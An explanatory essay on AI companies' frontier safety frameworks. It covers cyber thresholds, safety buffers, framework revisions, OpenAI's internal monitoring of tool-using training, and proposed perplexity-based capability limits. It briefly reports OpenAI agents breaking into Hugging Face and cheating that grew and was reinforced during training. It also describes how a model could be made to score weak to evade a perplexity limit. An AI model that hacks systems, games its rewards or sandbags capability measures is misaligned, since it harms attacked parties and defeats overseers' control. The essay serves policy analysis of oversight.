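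Version 2.0 of Google's framework, from February 2025, set the threshold for cyber uplift at roughly a tenfold reduction in the cost of high-impact attacks. Version 3.0 replaced this numerical threshold with the current wording about additional expected harm at severe scale. The newer wording is closer to what people care about, since a tenfold saving on a cheap attack that rarely works may not matter much. But testers can estimate a cost reduction from their results, whereas expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are and what they would do with the savings.

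### The safety buffer

The gap between an alert threshold, such as Google's, and the main threshold is often called a safety buffer. How well a buffer works depends on how often the company tests its models and how fast the models improve.

Suppose the company measures hacking ability by time horizon, sets its alert at half the critical level, and tests every six months. In the worst case, a model is just below the alert at one test, so the company does nothing until the next. If ability doubles every D months, then after m months it has grown by a factor of

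2^(m/D)

If time horizons double every eight months, they grow 1.7-fold between tests. The newest model at the next test is then at 84% of the critical level, which sets off the alert in time. If they double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold, and the newest model is 41% past the critical level at the next test.

| Doubling time | Level at the next test, tests six months apart | Level at the next test, tests three months apart |
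|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 84% of critical | 65% of critical |
| 4 months | 141% of critical | 84% of critical |
| 3.6 months | 159% of critical | 89% of critical |

An alert at half the critical level works only if the doubling time is longer than the gap between tests, and that condition doesn't allow for the time needed to build safeguards. If building them takes three months and tests are six months apart, the total delay can reach nine months. Even at the slower pace of doubling every eight months, models would then reach 109% of the critical level before the safeguards are ready.

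Google's framework lets the company test more often and adjust its alert thresholds when progress speeds up. The first version, from 2024, aimed for new tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress, or whenever effective computing power (which also counts improvements in algorithms) had grown sixfold. The three-month schedule would preserve the buffer at all three speeds in the table only if Google could then respond almost immediately.

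Buffers can also become too small when AI progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of general ability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. A buffer on that index that would have lasted a year at the old pace now lasts a little over six months. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their first frameworks in 2023, before this acceleration.

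The calculation assumes smooth growth, but abilities can jump from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range, while Astra solved it every time. Scheduled tests can warn a company of a jump like that only if they include unfinished versions of a model during training. OpenAI has no separate alert below Critical, so in practice the High level has to serve as the warning. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical.

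### What the companies changed

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Ties stronger safeguards to rising levels of ability |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Bars further development of a model that is still Critical after mitigation |
| May 2024 | Google 1.0 | Sets cyber thresholds for automated attacks and for help to amateurs |
| February 2025 | Google 2.0 | Defines cyber uplift by a tenfold fall in cost |
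| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Halts development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google 3.0 | Defines cyber uplift by expected harm |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Separates the company's own plans from its advice to the industry |
| April 2026 | Google 3.1 | Adds a lower tier of thresholds, but not for cyber |

OpenAI's first framework scored a model's risk with its safeguards in place. If the score was still Critical, OpenAI had to stop developing the model. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI assesses what the model can do and then separately assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. This is an improvement in one respect, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards and still use its abilities. But a halt now lasts only "until we have specified safeguards", which is a weaker condition than requiring the score to fall. The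 2025 framework partly makes up for this by also requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the rewrite. Until then, it had considered its models safe to release mainly because they weren't capable enough to do severe harm, and it expected that to change soon. It was also releasing models more often, so it needed tests it could repeat quickly. And it had learned from its own work and from other companies' frameworks.

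OpenAI's old framework tracked "model autonomy" as its own category. The new one kept self-improvement as a tracked category but moved long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction, to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI thought its threat models for this risk were not yet mature. The change looks unfortunate in hindsight, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face fifteen months later. Under the new framework, a model rated High in another category still needed a report on safeguards against misalignment, but the ability involved in the attack had no threshold of its own.

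Google called the first version of its framework exploratory and expected to revise it. That version had two cyber thresholds, and the current version has one, for uplift.

Anthropic has been the most open about why it changed course. Its original policy was meant to push its own staff to build safeguards and encourage other companies to adopt similar rules. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) writes that both worked to some extent. The company developed better filters against chemical and biological misuse because its policy required them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months.

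Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but that mostly didn't happen. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.

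The old policy also implied future safeguards that Anthropic doubted it could build alone. RAND, for instance, called the highest level on its security scale "currently not possible". Anthropic chose to promise only what it believed it could do alone, and to list separately what the whole industry should do. It decided against defining its future requirements loosely enough to meet easily because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

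Revisions have since become more frequent. According to Anthropic's version list, the company published four versions of the policy in the 20 months up to May 2025 and five from February to July 2026.

### After Astra

When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in September, it applied the wording of the 2025 framework, though it was already planning a replacement. On 18 August, it had written that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, outlines its safeguards for research, internal use and release.

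OpenAI has also adopted rules that aren't in its published framework. It now requires a monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools and a model "of Sol capability or higher". Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

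This amounts to a new threshold, which OpenAI defines by comparison with an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is easy to understand and quick to apply, and it avoids arguments about words like "hardened", although someone still has to decide what makes another model as capable as Sol. The threshold also covers work inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began. Its weakness as a long-term rule is that it is based on one of the models involved in that attack rather than on a judgment about how much harm is acceptable.

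### When rivals have already released the ability

Each company also has to decide what its threshold should require once someone else has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all make some allowance for this, on the conditions described earlier. They base these allowances on marginal risk, the extra harm that one company's model adds to what would happen anyway.

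Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a 5% chance of success without AI, and a company's model would raise that chance to 42% if it had no safeguards. If the attackers have no similar model to turn to, perfect safeguards prevent 370 break-ins. Then a rival publishes a model that has no safeguards and gives attackers a 40% chance. The company's safeguards now prevent only 20 break-ins, but they inconvenience honest customers as much as before.

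The calculation assumes that every attacker will switch to the rival's model. Some won't, because running a large open-weight model takes hardware and some skill, while using a commercial service takes only an account. The company's safeguards would therefore prevent more than the estimated 20 break-ins.

Fast progress makes these clauses more important. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a company might be able to invoke its clause roughly half a year after crossing a threshold. OpenAI could probably argue that its clause already applies to the High threshold, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are strong at hacking and have weak safeguards. It would be much harder to argue this for Critical. Kimi couldn't finish the Zero Energy range that Astra solved, so there is little evidence that anyone can download a model as capable as Astra.

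### Whether companies loosen rules as models approach them

The companies write their own thresholds, run most of the tests, interpret the results and decide when to change the rules. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, though a board committee oversees them. Everyone involved works for the company or sits on its board, and interpreting a threshold strictly can delay a product worth billions of dollars.

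Critics can also point to the timing of these revisions, because a promise to stop means little if the company can withdraw it as soon as stopping would hurt its business. Anthropic said it rewrote its policy "before we reach these higher levels". OpenAI began its latest rewrite in the month when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

The timing of a revision alone can't show whether a company is acting honestly, because an honest company would also revise its rules when a model gets close to a threshold. That is when people learn most about whether the threshold makes sense. Thresholds from 2023 were guesses about models that didn't exist yet, and Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces at the time. What a company does after a revision is better evidence, and so far that evidence is mixed.

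OpenAI rated Astra Critical without changing the definition, and accepted the resulting delays and higher costs. Anthropic dropped some of its promises about future models in February 2026, but two months later it withheld Mythos Preview from general release even though its policy didn't require it to. Neither company behaved as if it wanted only to avoid restrictions. But both acted voluntarily, and their behavior could change with new leaders, tighter competition or a shortage of money. Binding rules matter most in those circumstances, and Anthropic's revisions made its rules less binding.

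The companies also argue in their defence that restraint by one firm achieves little. That is a good reason not to promise a long unilateral halt. It is a less convincing reason for weaker safeguards on a model that is ahead of its rivals, because one firm's safeguards protect people most when its model is ahead. It also doesn't justify vague thresholds, since a company can publish a precise definition of a dangerous ability and still say openly that it won't stop alone.

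GovAI cautiously supports Anthropic's change. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that the company won't follow in practice, and it values the new risk reports and roadmap. But it notes that these still rely largely on self-reporting, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

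Outside assessors could ease the conflict of interest. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. They can expose a poor decision, but OpenAI still sets its thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

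### A limit on general ability

Hacking skill emerged as a by-product of general progress, so a company may discover it only after training the model. Better assessors wouldn't fix this additional weakness of cyber thresholds. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting general ability instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

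During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To measure how well it does this, researchers give it text that it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that really came next. For N tokens, the average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and the perplexity is e^L. Lower values are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

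Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports values of L of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula does, the typical probability its models give the correct token rose from 37% to more than 45%. Over this seemingly small change, the models became able to converse fluently, hack at an expert level and solve open problems in mathematics.

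Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One such milestone would be a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Companies would then set a new limit and repeat the process. Pachocki didn't propose a figure for the first limit.

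A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

A limit based on perplexity is attractive for cyber risk because it could take effect before anyone knows what a new model can do. It would also replace disputed wording with a number. Because it would bind several companies at once, it would address the complaint that one firm's restraint is pointless. A limit on computing power would share these advantages, but companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes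 a METR employee who prefers perplexity for this reason.

### What perplexity misses

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so such a limit would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder.

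Perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, can miss large gains in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Within that period, OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% to 76% in three months. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed all of that progress in hacking.

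The incentive to use more reinforcement learning is a particular problem for cyber risk. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of its training runs, and that the training reinforced it. If companies couldn't improve pretraining and put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, their models might get no better at predicting text but become more inclined to break rules to finish a task. According to Lorica's account of Kaplan's reply, companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, and progress would then speed up once the limit rose.

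Comparing losses between companies' models is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,040, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.58. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

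A company could cheat a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by making a strong model look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would score terribly on ordinary text, because it would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case. They support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme, though they think other ways of slowing progress would work better.

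No one knows, either, which skills a model will have at a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki acknowledges a similar problem, that the measure isn't tied to tests people can act on. A limit of 0.70 might stop a model that could break into a power grid, or it might allow that model and stop only the next one. Companies would therefore still need cyber thresholds to decide who gets a model and with what safeguards.

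It is uncertain how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. One estimate comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which compared open-weight reasoning models and found that, among models with the same perplexity, general ability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit would at best roughly halve the speed of progress.

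That could lengthen the doubling time for hacking ability from four months to nearly eight, so an alert at half the critical level would again give warning in time, even with tests six months apart. But hacking may depend more on reinforcement learning than general ability does, and companies under a limit would put more effort into that kind of training. The real slowdown in hacking could therefore be much smaller.
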